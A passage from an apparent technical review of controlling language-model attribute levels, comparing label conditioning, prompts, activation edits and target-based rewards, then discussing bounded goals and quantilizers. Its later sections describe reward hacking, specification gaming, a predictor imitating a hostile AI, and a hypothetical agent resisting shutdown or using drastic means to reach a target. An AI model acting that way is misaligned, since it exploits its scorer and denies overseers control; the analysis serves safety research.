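In experiments on text, success also drops sharply when the target lies outside the training range. Padmakumar, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Extrapolative Controlled Sequence Generation via Iterative Refinement*, trained a model to edit restaurant and business reviews towards a desired sentiment, given as a number. The training scores ran from 2 to 4. The model succeeded 77.3 per cent of the time when the goal was to push a review past 2.5 or 3.5, but 21.5 per cent of the time for 1.5 and 4.5, which are outside the training range. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat,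 because the model had practised only small edits and the distant targets required large ones. Another model, trained to move the sentiment slightly up or down, succeeded 61.0 per cent of the time outside the range when it was applied ten times in a row and a scorer chose among its attempts.

How the label represents a number matters most here. In *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*, Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) trained models on sentences of up to 20 words and asked for sentences of 21 to 30. They also trained models on reviews with two to five stars and asked for one-star reviews. The table shows how often the output had exactly the commanded value. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time.

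| How the input represents the number | Length, LSTM | Length, transformer | Stars, LSTM | Stars, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separately learned code for each value | 10.0% | 11.1% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| A fixed code made of waves | 8.9% | 13.3% | 37.0% | 15.0% |
| The number itself | 93.3% | 62.2% | 20.0% | Not reported |
| The number itself, repeated many times | 100.0% | 7.8% | 35.0% | 36.0% |

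When each level has its own learned code, the model fails at 25 because it never trained the code for that level. Control tokens such as Quark's have the same limitation. Feeding in the number itself usually works better, and Allie's blended rating labels come close to doing that. A number written as text is a different case, because the model reads it as tokens. Length was also unusually easy to control, because the models received a running count of the words so far. For sentiment, no method got much more than a third of outputs right, and the classifier that judged them was only about 65 per cent accurate.

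Commands outside the training range sometimes work. On the Atari game Seaquest, Chen and colleagues got higher returns than any in their data by commanding them. Hu's command of 5.0, above nearly all the training rewards, also improved the answers.

### Hitting the score and missing the quality

A model can hit the commanded score exactly and still produce a response whose true quality differs from that score. Suppose each label is the response's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and the labels have mean 0 and variance 1. True quality accounts for 0.6 of that variance, a share called the reliability. Suppose also that the model has perfectly learned the conditional distribution of responses given their labels.

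Among responses labelled 2, those whose errors happened to be positive are over-represented. The average true quality given the label is

covariance of quality and label ÷ variance of label × 2 = 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

A command two units above the mean therefore yields an average quality only 1.2 units above it. Individual responses vary around 1.2 with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49. Commands below the mean shrink the same way, so a command of −2 gives an average of −1.2. The miss is smaller near the mean, where a command of 0.5 misses by only 0.2.

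Whether anyone notices the shortfall depends on the source of the error. If the scorer makes the same mistake every time it scores a given response, rescoring the outputs gives the commanded 2.0, and the model appears to hit the target exactly. If the labels came from human raters whose errors vary from one rating to the next, new ratings would average 1.2. To get a true quality of 2, the user would have to command 3.3, a level that only about 4 in 10,000 training labels reach. The shortfall at high commanded levels would be worse if the errors had longer tails than a bell curve.

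Yuan and colleagues observed such a gap in images. They used a neural network with a random final layer as the true reward, which in practice favoured colourful scenes, and trained a second network to predict it. As they raised the target from 1 to 16, the predicted reward of the generated images rose but also moved further from the true reward. At high targets, the images became more vivid and visibly worse. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in language models when they rescored Rewards-in-Context with new reward models and much of its performance disappeared.

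### More data, finer labels or recalibration

Recalibration, or picking the command whose measured average is closest to the target, takes the least effort of the three remedies, but it does not narrow the spread. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect recalibration to work for agents. It proves that the gap between commanded and actual returns consists mainly of a small bias and a random error that shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded episodes. The error varies smoothly with the command, so a user can measure it at a few commands and estimate it for those in between. The proof assumes a nearly deterministic environment and data that include the commanded return.

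They tested the idea on nine simulated robot tasks with a limit on safety costs such as collisions or speeding. The agents took two commands, one for reward and one for cost. When the commanded cost equalled the limit, the agents exceeded the limit on two tasks, with average costs of 2.23 and 1.12 times the limit. A procedure that began with cautious commands and adjusted them according to the measured results kept the average cost below the limit on all nine tasks, including those two, where it was 0.77 and 0.90 times the limit. The aim was to stay under the limit, so the results are less informative about whether agents avoid both overshooting and undershooting a commanded level. On one task, the cost was close to zero with either method.

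The table gives the likely effect of each remedy on each cause of error.

| Cause | More data | Finer labels | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples at a level | Helps, if the data are at that level | Makes it worse | Can correct the average |
| Level unattainable for the prompt | No | No | No |
| Coarse bands | No | Helps | Only by choosing a nearer band |
| Badly learned numerals | Helps | Makes it worse | Can correct the average |
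| Correlated attributes | Helps, if the data include rare combinations | No | Limited by the rare combinations |
| Text outweighs the label | Helps, if text and label sometimes disagree | No | Can correct the average on similar prompts |
| Low temperature | No | No | Can correct the average |
| Command beyond the range | Helps, if it extends the range | No | Only if some command reaches the target |
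| Errors in the labels | More ratings per response help | No | Needs an independent measure of quality |

The simplest fix for low temperature is to sample at a temperature of 1, though the text may then contain more mistakes. Finer labels require more data because each label has fewer examples. Dividing 100,000 responses into 10 equal groups leaves 10,000 examples per label, while 1,000 groups leave 100. Labels that encode their position on the scale, as Allie's do, reduce this need for data because the model can apply what it learns about one level to neighbouring levels.

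## Do prompts, activation edits or target-based rewards hit a level more precisely?

Besides training on labels, ways to set a level include describing it in the prompt, changing the model's activations while it writes, and training the model with a reward that is highest at the commanded level. The studies of these methods use different models, attributes and scorers, so most of their figures can be compared only within a study.

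### Describing the level in words

Zhou and colleagues tested prompting in 2024 on models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. GPT-4 wrote 300 questions for each of five attributes (anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness), and each model answered at ten levels.

To measure anger, for example, GPT-4 compared responses in pairs and picked the angrier one. A program turned these choices into Elo ratings, treating each choice like the result of a chess game. People's choices on a sample of pairs closely matched what the ratings predicted. Conciseness was measured by word count.

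The simplest prompts used the same ten adverbs of degree for every attribute, from "extremely not" through "a little bit" to "extremely". The tuned prompts used phrases chosen for each model and attribute, such as "slightly relaxed" and "extremely enraged". To choose them, the researchers tried 20 candidates on separate questions and kept the ten that worked best together. They also tested each model with phrases chosen for the other models. The table shows GPT-4's results on the paper's own scale, where lower is better.

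| Attribute | Calibration error, general adverbs | Calibration error, phrases tuned for other models | Calibration error, phrases tuned for GPT-4 | Spread, general adverbs | Spread, phrases tuned for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 1.27 | 1.03 |
| Happiness | 1.76 | 1.25 | 0.45 | 1.31 | 1.33 |
| Formality | 1.75 | 1.29 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Understandability | 2.01 | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.64 | 1.06 |
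| Conciseness | 7.17 | 1.63 | 0.79 | 3.81 | 3.41 |

Tuning cut the calibration error by about half or more on every attribute, but it clearly narrowed the spread only for understandability. Recalibrating a label-trained model has the same limit.

A phrase that worked for one model often failed for another. The best phrase for getting a formality of 3 was "highly inappropriate" for GPT-4 and "neutral" for Llama 2 70B, and the best phrases for two models were sometimes in a different order, so a developer has to repeat the tuning for each model. *Beyond Steering* reports that prompting shows promise for putting one concept, such as humour, at a point on a continuous scale, but does much worse with two concepts at once.

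### Measuring the miss and the side effect

Chang and colleagues measure both kinds of error in the same space. Let s, t and o be the positions of the source text, the target and the model's output, with every attribute scaled from 0 to 1. Double bars denote the length of a vector.

steering error = ‖t − o‖

miscalibration = ‖part of (t − o) along (t − s)‖ / ‖t − s‖

orthogonality = ‖part of (t − o) at right angles to (t − s)‖ / ‖o − s‖

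They call the side effect orthogonality. Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3, and the user wants to raise the difficulty to 0.7 without changing the formality. The model's rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. The difficulty is 0.1 short of the target, out of a requested change of 0.4, so the miscalibration is 0.25. The formality changed by 0.4, out of a total movement of 0.5, so the orthogonality is 0.8. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or 0.41, nearly all of it from the side effect.

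The main test paired each of 64 texts with 32 rewriting goals, giving 2,048 cases. The texts came from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and plot synopses. Each goal required changing three of the four attributes (reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length). The prompts expressed the size of a change only roughly, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5. The scoring grouped targets and outputs into the same bands, so a model would not lose points for the prompt's vagueness.

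Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for levels picked at random. Its median orthogonality was 0.718, the lowest of any model tested, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees between the rewrite's movement and the requested direction. Larger models were better at changing the text by the right amount, but not much better at keeping the other attributes unchanged.

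Many of these side effects followed correlations between attributes. When the prompt asked for harder text without mentioning formality, Llama-3.3-70B also tended to make the text more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions.

More detailed prompts reduced the miscalibration of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.667 to as little as 0.444, but its side effects remained severe. Generating four responses and keeping the one closest to the target lowered its median steering error to 0.404, better than any of the models achieved with a single response. The model can therefore write closer responses but rarely does. More sampling soon requires a lot of compute for little improvement, as each doubling of the number of responses lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

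### Rewarding closeness to the target

As with the original SteerLM, training on labelled data does not test what the model itself writes for a command. It also penalises an improbable synonym as much as an equally improbable word that ruins the level. Reinforcement learning can train for the hit directly. The model responds to a command c, the scorer gives the response a reward r, and training maximises −(r − c)². Over many responses,

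average of (r − c)² = (average r − c)² + variance of r

The first term on the right is the squared calibration error and the second is the squared spread, so this objective reduces both.

Adding the usual KL penalty, with weight β, gives the optimum

p\*(y|x,c) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(−(r(x,y) − c)²/β)

The last factor is largest at the commanded level and falls on both sides. In the toy example with three kinds of reply and a command of 2, replies with reward 2 have a share of 54 per cent when β is 1 and 96 per cent when β is 0.25. As β approaches zero, the distribution approaches what a perfect reward-conditioned model would learn. The two kinds of training therefore have the same ideal result, but they correct different mistakes along the way.

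Chang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the squared steering error as a penalty. They steered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of the two. The table shows average results for 1,024 goals on new texts.

| Method | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 responses | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
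| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full error reduced it by 60 per cent and did much better than picking the best of 128 responses. Part of this gain came from getting the model to do the task at all. Before training, its miscalibration was close to 1, the value that copying the source text would give, and 13 per cent of its rewrites were exact copies. These copies also kept its early side effects artificially low. Training on only one part of the error made the other part worse.

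The side effects remained, and rose slightly as a share of total movement, from 0.147 to 0.160. A further test used requests to change both attributes, which the model had not seen in training. Before training, orthogonality was 0.216 for changes in the same direction and 0.330 for changes in opposite directions. Afterwards it was 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that the model controls the attributes more independently, but the gap closed mainly because the easier, same-direction requests got worse.

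This experiment did not include a label-trained model. In the nearest comparison, Malik's, adding a squared-distance reward to a label-trained Llama 2 roughly halved its squared error on language level. Both results depend on a scorer that measures the attribute well. Training also still maximizes a reward, here closeness to a target.

### Reasoning for a set number of tokens

Length is the easiest attribute to score, because a program can count tokens without error. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used it to control how long a model reasons before it answers. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2048 tokens." to each mathematics problem and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the reward

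(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |requested length − actual length|

Missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3, so a correct answer of the wrong length usually scores higher than a wrong answer of the right length. The requested lengths in training ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens. The tests used four lengths between 512 and 3,600 tokens, and the table shows the errors as percentages of the requested length.

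| Type of question | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average error after more training | Root-mean-square error after more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

The 3 per cent figure describes only the average length. A typical response to a mathematics problem missed the requested length by about 18 per cent, or 377 tokens for a request of 2,048, and nearly all of this error was spread between responses. On general-knowledge questions, most of the error was calibration error. It was largest at high requested lengths, probably because the questions did not need that much reasoning.

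Another 500 training steps nearly halved the model's typical length error on mathematics, but it then solved slightly fewer problems at long lengths. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that following length commands more strictly left it less room to think for longer about hard problems. Even before the extra steps, the model was about 1 per cent less accurate than one trained without length commands.

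A program can also enforce a length directly. S1, an earlier method, cuts the reasoning off at the limit or adds the word "Wait" to keep it going. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 solved 20 to 25 percentage points more problems than S1, which often stopped the model in the middle of its reasoning. Helpfulness can't be enforced this way, because a program can't cut a response off when its helpfulness reaches 3.

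Users who only want to limit costs need a maximum length rather than an exact one, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version for them. Its reward for a correct answer rises as the response gets shorter and falls gradually once the response exceeds the limit. This version was as accurate as the model without length commands and often used up to half as many tokens as the exact version.

The Korean company NAVER has adopted both rewards. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 300 training steps with the exact reward, followed by about 100 with the maximum reward. The instruction is "Think for maximum N tokens", where N is 1,024, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. NAVER used only these five values to speed up learning, so its model was trained on far fewer levels than L1 was.

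### Fixing an average over many outputs

Some targets concern a collection of responses. Someone may want half of a model's biographies to be about women, which no single biography can satisfy. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the distribution that has the required average and the smallest KL divergence from the original model. For a feature φ(x), such as 1 if a biography is about a woman and 0 otherwise, the solution has the form

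p(x) ∝ a(x) · exp(λφ(x))

where a(x) is the original probability and λ is a number chosen to give the right average. With the reward as the feature, this is the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with λ = 1/β. Fixing an average therefore does nothing by itself to narrow the spread, as in the toy model with a penalty weight of 2.18.

The same framework can describe the other methods. If the feature is "has reward 2" and the required average is 100 per cent, the solution keeps only the replies with reward 2, as ideal reward conditioning does. If the feature is the squared distance from the commanded level, requiring a small average gives the same formula as rewarding closeness to that level.

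To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues reweight samples from the original model until their weighted average matches the target. They then train a new model to imitate the reweighted distribution. They tested this on a version of GPT-2 trained to write biographies. The first row of the table shows one experiment, and the other four rows show targets that a second model had to meet at the same time.

| Share of biographies | Before | Target | After |
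|---|---|---|---|
| About women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| About art | 10.9% | 40% | 31.6% |
| About science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| About business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| About sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

The method came within two points of both targets for sports and business, but fell well short wherever it had to make something rare much more common. Up to 10 points of the 13.3-point shortfall for women could come from the search for λ, which the researchers stopped once the squared distance from the target was below 0.01. The rest would come from the new model's imperfect imitation. When the targets were 100 per cent scientists and 50 per cent women, the method reached 74.7 and 28.8 per cent.

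### Editing activations

Activations are the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. To find a vector for formality, for example, researchers can run a model on formal and informal text and take the average difference between the activations. During generation, a program multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds the result to the activations. The model needs no retraining, and adjusting the strength seems to offer a simple way to control how formal the output is.

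However, a given edit strength does not produce a fixed level of a concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorted responses at each strength by whether they contained too little of the concept, enough, or too much. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts, prompts, editing methods and models. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that stronger edits usually brought out the concept more, but past a certain point they noticeably harmed fluency and the model's ability to follow instructions. The edits were also less reliable for finely specified targets than for broad ones.

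Zhou and colleagues compared activation edits with tuned prompts on three open models. Prompting had the lower calibration error in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and attribute. The spread with edits was about a third of prompting's or less for conciseness, but usually wider than prompting's for the other attributes.

A fixed vector keeps pushing even after the text has reached the desired level. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*, built a method, Pre-Control, that pushes less as it gets closer. A small network reads the activations h at the model's last layer and predicts the score V(h) that the finished response will receive. If the target is τ, the program changes the activations before each token by the rule

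h ← h − α · ∇(V(h) − τ)²

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to h and α sets the step size. Since the gradient equals 2(V(h) − τ) · ∇V(h), a predicted score of 0.8 with a target of 0.5 pushes the score down, a prediction of 0.2 pushes it up, and a prediction of 0.5 leaves the activations alone.

The tests used two models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each target specified five attributes, each scored from 0 to 4. A response counted as a hit only if all five scores matched the target, and the researchers left out prompts where the unedited model already succeeded. Pre-Control hit the target 6.6 to 30.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the target, compared with 2.2 to 9.5 per cent for prompting. It also had more hits than three other editing methods in all eight comparisons.

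These rates are low partly because the test is strict. A model that independently hit each attribute 60 per cent of the time would hit all five only 8 per cent of the time. The total distance from the target is more informative, and the edits sometimes barely changed it. With a target of 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and verbosity, Llama-3.2-3B missed by a total of 2.19 points without edits and 2.16 with them. SteerLM 2.0 trained on the same combination, but nobody ran it on this test. The largest improvement was on answers about code with a target of 2 for every attribute, where the total fell from 2.95 to 1.95.

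Recent benchmarks have not shown that activation edits are more dependable than prompts. In *RealControlBench* (October 2026), Cai, Hu and colleagues learned directions from prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, then tested whether adding the direction could replace the instruction. Over five such instructions, the best edits succeeded 28 to 39 per cent of the time on three models, compared with 90 to 96 per cent for prompting. No edit got a model to end its response with a specified sentence.

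The same benchmark tested prompts and activation edits for shortening reasoning on mathematics problems. On Qwen3-8B, a prompt cut the length by 41.5 per cent while accuracy fell from 80.6 to 77.0 per cent, and no edit cut the length by more than 3.2 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt cut the length by 29.6 per cent while accuracy fell from 50.6 to 47.2 per cent, and the strongest edit cut the length by 22.8 per cent while accuracy fell to 33.8 per cent. These tests targeted a property or a direction of change, so they measure reliability and side effects but not precision at intermediate levels.

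*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Xizhe Zhang, November 2026) did set intermediate targets for how strongly a model favoured the correct option in a multiple-choice question over the wrong ones. A program measured the average over a batch of questions, compared it with the target, adjusted the strength of the edits and measured again. The paper tested three ways of choosing where to edit, and the table shows how many of 48 targets the most successful one reached.

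| Subject of the questions | No edit | Same directions for every question | Directions computed for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 6 | 8 | 46 |
| Science and technology | 3 | 7 | 47 |

With directions computed for each question, the feedback nearly always found an edit strength that worked. But computing these directions requires knowing the answer, because they come from comparing the question with a copy in which the correct option and a wrong one are swapped. Without the answer, edits did little better than no edit. The successful edits also changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by an average KL divergence of at least 0.11, above Zhang's limit of 0.001.

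Zhang's experiment on refusals also shows that correct ordering is little evidence of calibration. The refusal score moved in perfect order as the edit strength rose in all 48 runs. Yet the feedback reached at most 22 of 40 targets, including 10 that the model had met before any edit.

### What each method costs

Most of the cost comes either before use or with every response.

| Method | Before use | For each response | To change the level |
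|---|---|---|---|
| Training on labels | Score a dataset and fine-tune | Nothing extra | Change the label |
| Tuned phrases | Score trial responses for each model and attribute | Nothing extra | Change the phrase |
| Best of N | Nothing | Write and score N responses | Change the target |
| Reward for closeness | Sample, score and train repeatedly | Nothing extra | Change the command |
| Distributional control | Sample, score and train repeatedly | Nothing extra | Train again |
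| Fixed activation edit | Find a direction and test strengths | Very little | Change the strength |
| Pre-Control | Train a small network on scored responses | A gradient step for each token | Change the target |

For occasional requests, tuned phrases take the least work, and scoring a few responses and keeping the one closest to the target also narrows the spread. For many requests on one scale, the evidence best supports training with a reward for closeness to the target, at least for attributes that a program can measure reliably, such as length and reading difficulty. The advantage of this training is much less certain for helpfulness or honesty, where it may bring the model's scores closer to the target without doing the same for the quality people would see.

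Labels and rewards for closeness also work well in sequence. Reinforcement learning improves slowly if the model never writes anything near the commanded level, and training on labels first can help it do so. For levels with few examples, developers could use activation edits to generate more. Zhang, Ye and colleagues used Pre-Control to produce 15,000 training examples in 2.1 GPU-hours, then trained a model on them. The trained model needed no edits and achieved a better range of trade-offs than one trained on the best of 50,000 ordinary samples, which took 7.8 GPU-hours. They were aiming for high scores on two competing attributes, so it is untested whether the same approach would produce examples for the middle of a scale.

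## Could a reward command set a bounded goal?

A bounded target is a goal of reaching a stated level and no more. The main argument for one is that scorers make errors. Among enough responses, some will get high scores they don't deserve, and a system that looks for the highest score will tend to find them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this by using one reward model in place of human judges and training a second on its ratings. Past a certain point, pushing up the second model's score lowered the first one's. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise warns that strong optimisation can systematically exploit small imperfections in a scorer.

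Suppose a model has 10,000 equally likely responses to a prompt, and ten of them exploit a scoring fault to get the ten highest scores. A system that maximises the score always writes one of those ten. An ideal reward-conditioned model told to write a response from the top fifth draws from 2,000 responses, so it writes one of the ten only 0.5 per cent of the time. If it is told to write one from the middle fifth, it never writes any of the ten.

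This example favours the middle fifth because the fault lifts every bad response to the very top of the scale. A different fault might lift a terrible response from the bottom to the middle, and then the middle command would produce it.

### Asking for an exact level

Hubinger and colleagues like Decision Transformers because they see a danger in asking a very capable language model for too much. They treat such a model as a predictor of text that could exist in the world, and a command as evidence about that world. If the user asks for a result that no ordinary person could produce, the most likely author may be a far more capable AI, possibly a hostile one, and an accurate predictor would write what that AI would write. A user who can command an exact level can ask for the best result the model can produce and no more, since asking for more would add danger without improving the result.

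The same control makes it easy to command a reward far above any in the training data, such as 50 when the training rewards end at 5. For that reason, Hubinger and colleagues judge Decision Transformers more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning when used carelessly. Hu's model responded to a command of −5 with an unrelated request for Python code, which was harmless, but a user could hardly have predicted it. Developers can reduce the risk by rejecting commands outside the range that the data cover well.

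This argument supports precise commands but not mediocre ones, because the limit of a model's ability is near the top of the scale. Hubinger and colleagues also doubt that training on labels is automatically safer than reinforcement learning. If the labelled text differs a lot from the pretraining text, they see no particular reason to expect the pretrained model's safety properties to survive.

### How far conditioning can move a model

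Ideal conditioning limits how much more likely any kind of response can become. Let B be the set of responses to some prompt that fall in the commanded band, and let q be the share of the base model's responses that belong to B. The base model here is the distribution of responses in the training data, before anyone conditions on a reward. For any event E, such as a response that contains dangerous instructions,

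P(E | B) = P(E and B) / P(B) ≤ P(E) / q

The inequality holds because E and B cannot happen together more often than E happens at all. So no event can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If the band holds a fifth of the responses, a harm that the base model produces once in 10,000 responses can rise to at most 5 in 10,000, and only if every harmful response lies in the commanded band. If the harmful responses are spread evenly over the five bands, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

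The same reasoning covers harms of different sizes. If each response has a harm of zero or more, the average harm within the band is at most the overall average divided by q. Pure maximisation has no such limit, because it always picks the response with the highest reward, even if that response originally had a probability of one in a billion.

KL-penalised reinforcement learning has a comparable limit if the reward is bounded, and Hubinger and colleagues recommend bounded rewards partly for this reason. When the reward runs from 0 to R, the factor exp(r/β) runs from 1 to exp(R/β), so no response can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the original model. With R = 1 and a penalty weight β of 0.25, that limit is about 55 times.

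Real models only approximate the conditional distribution, and small errors can outweigh the limit. If a model's KL error over a whole response is ε, the probability that it writes outside the band can be as high as 1 − e^(−ε), and the limit doesn't cover what it writes there. With an ε of 0.01, up to about 1 per cent of responses could fall outside, which is twenty times the 5 in 10,000 from the example. Most of those would probably be ordinary responses with the wrong score, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee it.

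### Narrow bands, difficult prompts and repeated rounds

The limit depends on how many responses the band holds, not where it lies. The middle fifth and the top fifth of responses have the same limit, while a narrow middle band has a higher, and therefore weaker, limit than a wide top band. Dividing the scale into a hundred equal groups instead of five makes a command more precise but raises the limit from 5 to 100.

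Commanding a reward in the middle of the scale selects less strongly for the scorer's errors than commanding a high one. The table uses the earlier example of noisy labels, in which scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and true quality accounts for 60 per cent of the variance.

| Commanded band | Limit on any event | Average score | Average true quality | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
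| Middle fifth | 5 times | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top fifth | 5 times | 1.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Middle hundredth | 100 times | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top hundredth | 100 times | 2.67 | 1.60 | 1.07 |

The scorer overrates responses from the top bands the most, but they are still the best responses. If its errors are mild and evenly scattered, commanding a middle band lowers quality and gains only an accurate score. A middle band is safer when some errors are large and hide something harmful, as with the ten exploiting responses.

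A band can also hold a far smaller share of the responses to one prompt than of all responses together. Quark ranks responses to all prompts together, so a prompt that nearly always draws toxic text might have only one response in 1,000 clean enough for the top quantile. For that prompt, q is 1/1,000, and the rate of some other harm could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Ranking the responses to each prompt separately, as Abadal Lloret and colleagues did for Reddit summaries, gives every prompt the same q.

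Repeated rounds weaken the limit further. If a model trains only on the responses it wrote under the previous round's top-fifth command, each round can multiply the probability of a harm by up to 5. After six rounds the limit is a factor of 5⁶, or 15,625, so it no longer prevents a harm that began at 1 in 10,000 from becoming certain.

Quark keeps its old responses in the pool, which slows the growth considerably. The limits here assume that every round adds the same number of responses and that the program ranks each prompt's responses separately. After the first round, the model may write the harm up to 5 times as often as the original did. Half of the next pool comes from the original model and half from the new one, so the harm is at most 3 times as common in the pool and at most 15 times as common in its top fifth. The limits for the next four rounds are 35, 70, 126 and 210. After 16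 rounds, the number in Quark's toxicity experiment, the limit would be 4,845 times the original rate.

These numbers are upper bounds, and actual harm may stay far below them or fall. But the bounds apply to every token. A user who commands the middle fifth after many rounds gets the middle of a pool that has moved a long way from the original model, so a modest command doesn't undo the earlier optimisation.

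### Quantilizers

The limit predates reward-conditioned language models. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. The institute's summary, *New paper* (2015), reports that the average cost of relying on a quantilizer that uses the top 10 per cent is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and that no other strategy does better under this kind of limit on cost.

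Hubinger and colleagues describe choosing an exact reward as treating a Decision Transformer like a quantilizer. The comparison fits best when the command is for a high band of rewards, because a quantilizer always samples from the top fraction q of actions, whereas a reward command can select a band anywhere on the scale.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when the guarantee fails. It splits an action's true value into the stated reward and a hidden part, which covers everything the designer left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −k over human demonstrations, then by the same inequality as before, the average true value of a quantilizer's actions is at least their average stated reward minus k/q.

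The guarantee disappears if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Suppose half of the demonstrators gain a hidden 1,000 points for their employer and the other half lose a hidden 1,000. The hidden part averages zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the demonstrators who lose points have the higher stated rewards, picking from the top half by stated reward selects only them. Carey proved that in this unrestricted case, a guarantee still holds only for copying the demonstrations as they are.

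Carey also ran quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. A car earned reward for being far to the right instead of finishing, a one-legged robot for leaning forward instead of moving ahead, and a pinball player for a score it could raise by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained to maximise these rewards exploited all three, and the quantilizers did better at the intended tasks. Only the quantilizer that copied the top 1 per cent of robot demonstrations did substantially better than plain imitation, and on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied in theory only to pinball, and it assumes a perfect quantilizer, whereas Carey's had learned from 380 recorded games.

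How safe a quantilizer is depends on its base distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap containing one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. For a language model, the base distribution is whatever the model would otherwise write. If 1 in 100 of those responses contains a certain harm, sampling from the top fifth only guarantees that the harm appears in at most 5 in 100.

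### What a middling score leaves open

A score of 5 out of 10 doesn't specify what is wrong with a response. A program that passes half of its tests may be unfinished, or complete but seriously faulty. An answer rated 3 for honesty may be vague, or may mix true statements with a lie. High scores are more informative about the response, because there are usually fewer ways to do everything right.

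With ideal conditioning, the model's answers at each reward level at least have the same mix of faults as the training answers at that level. If 95 per cent of the middling answers in the training data are merely incomplete, 95 per cent of the model's middling answers will be too. A developer can therefore read a sample of the training answers in each reward band before offering that command to users. The sample won't show faults that are rare or hard to see, and an imperfect model may not keep the proportions. Luo's model, for example, gave more wrong answers when the critique it was given described a correct but verbose answer.

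A developer could also set a separate level for each attribute, such as high harmlessness and medium helpfulness. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes a related approach called satisficing, which means settling for good enough. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward while trying to keep the others above chosen thresholds. At each token, it considers several candidates, estimates the rewards each would lead to, and gives more weight to any reward at risk of falling below its threshold. SITAlign needs no retraining, but it has to estimate at every token how the response will end.

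To show that a threshold can be enough, the paper sorted responses from a 7-billion-parameter model into six bands by a harmlessness score that ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless, so raising the score further would bring little benefit. Up to a tenth of the responses above the threshold may still have been harmful, so passing it does not guarantee that a response is harmless. In the main comparison, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than that of a method that maximises a weighted sum.

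SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, so its overall goal is unbounded. Commanding a middle level of helpfulness would remove that last maximisation, but the side effects in Guo's experiments suggest that it would also change the other attributes.

### Bounded scores and unbounded effort

An agent can put unlimited effort into a limited goal. Suppose the task is to get one document to an office by Friday. Sending one courier works 90 per cent of the time, and hiring every courier in the city always works. An agent that maximises its chance of success hires them all. An agent with a modest target might likewise try to prevent people from switching it off, since being switched off could stop it from reaching the target.

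Conditioning handles this case much better than maximising. If the base agent hires the whole fleet once in 10,000 attempts, conditioning on delivery raises the rate to about 1.1 in 10,000. The rate rises slightly because the drastic plan always succeeds, but it stays low because the base agent rarely chooses that plan. MIRI's summary gives a similar reply to the worry that an agent aiming only for a good-enough result might build a maximiser to obtain it. A quantilizer will rarely hand decisions to a maximiser if doing so is bizarre under the base distribution.

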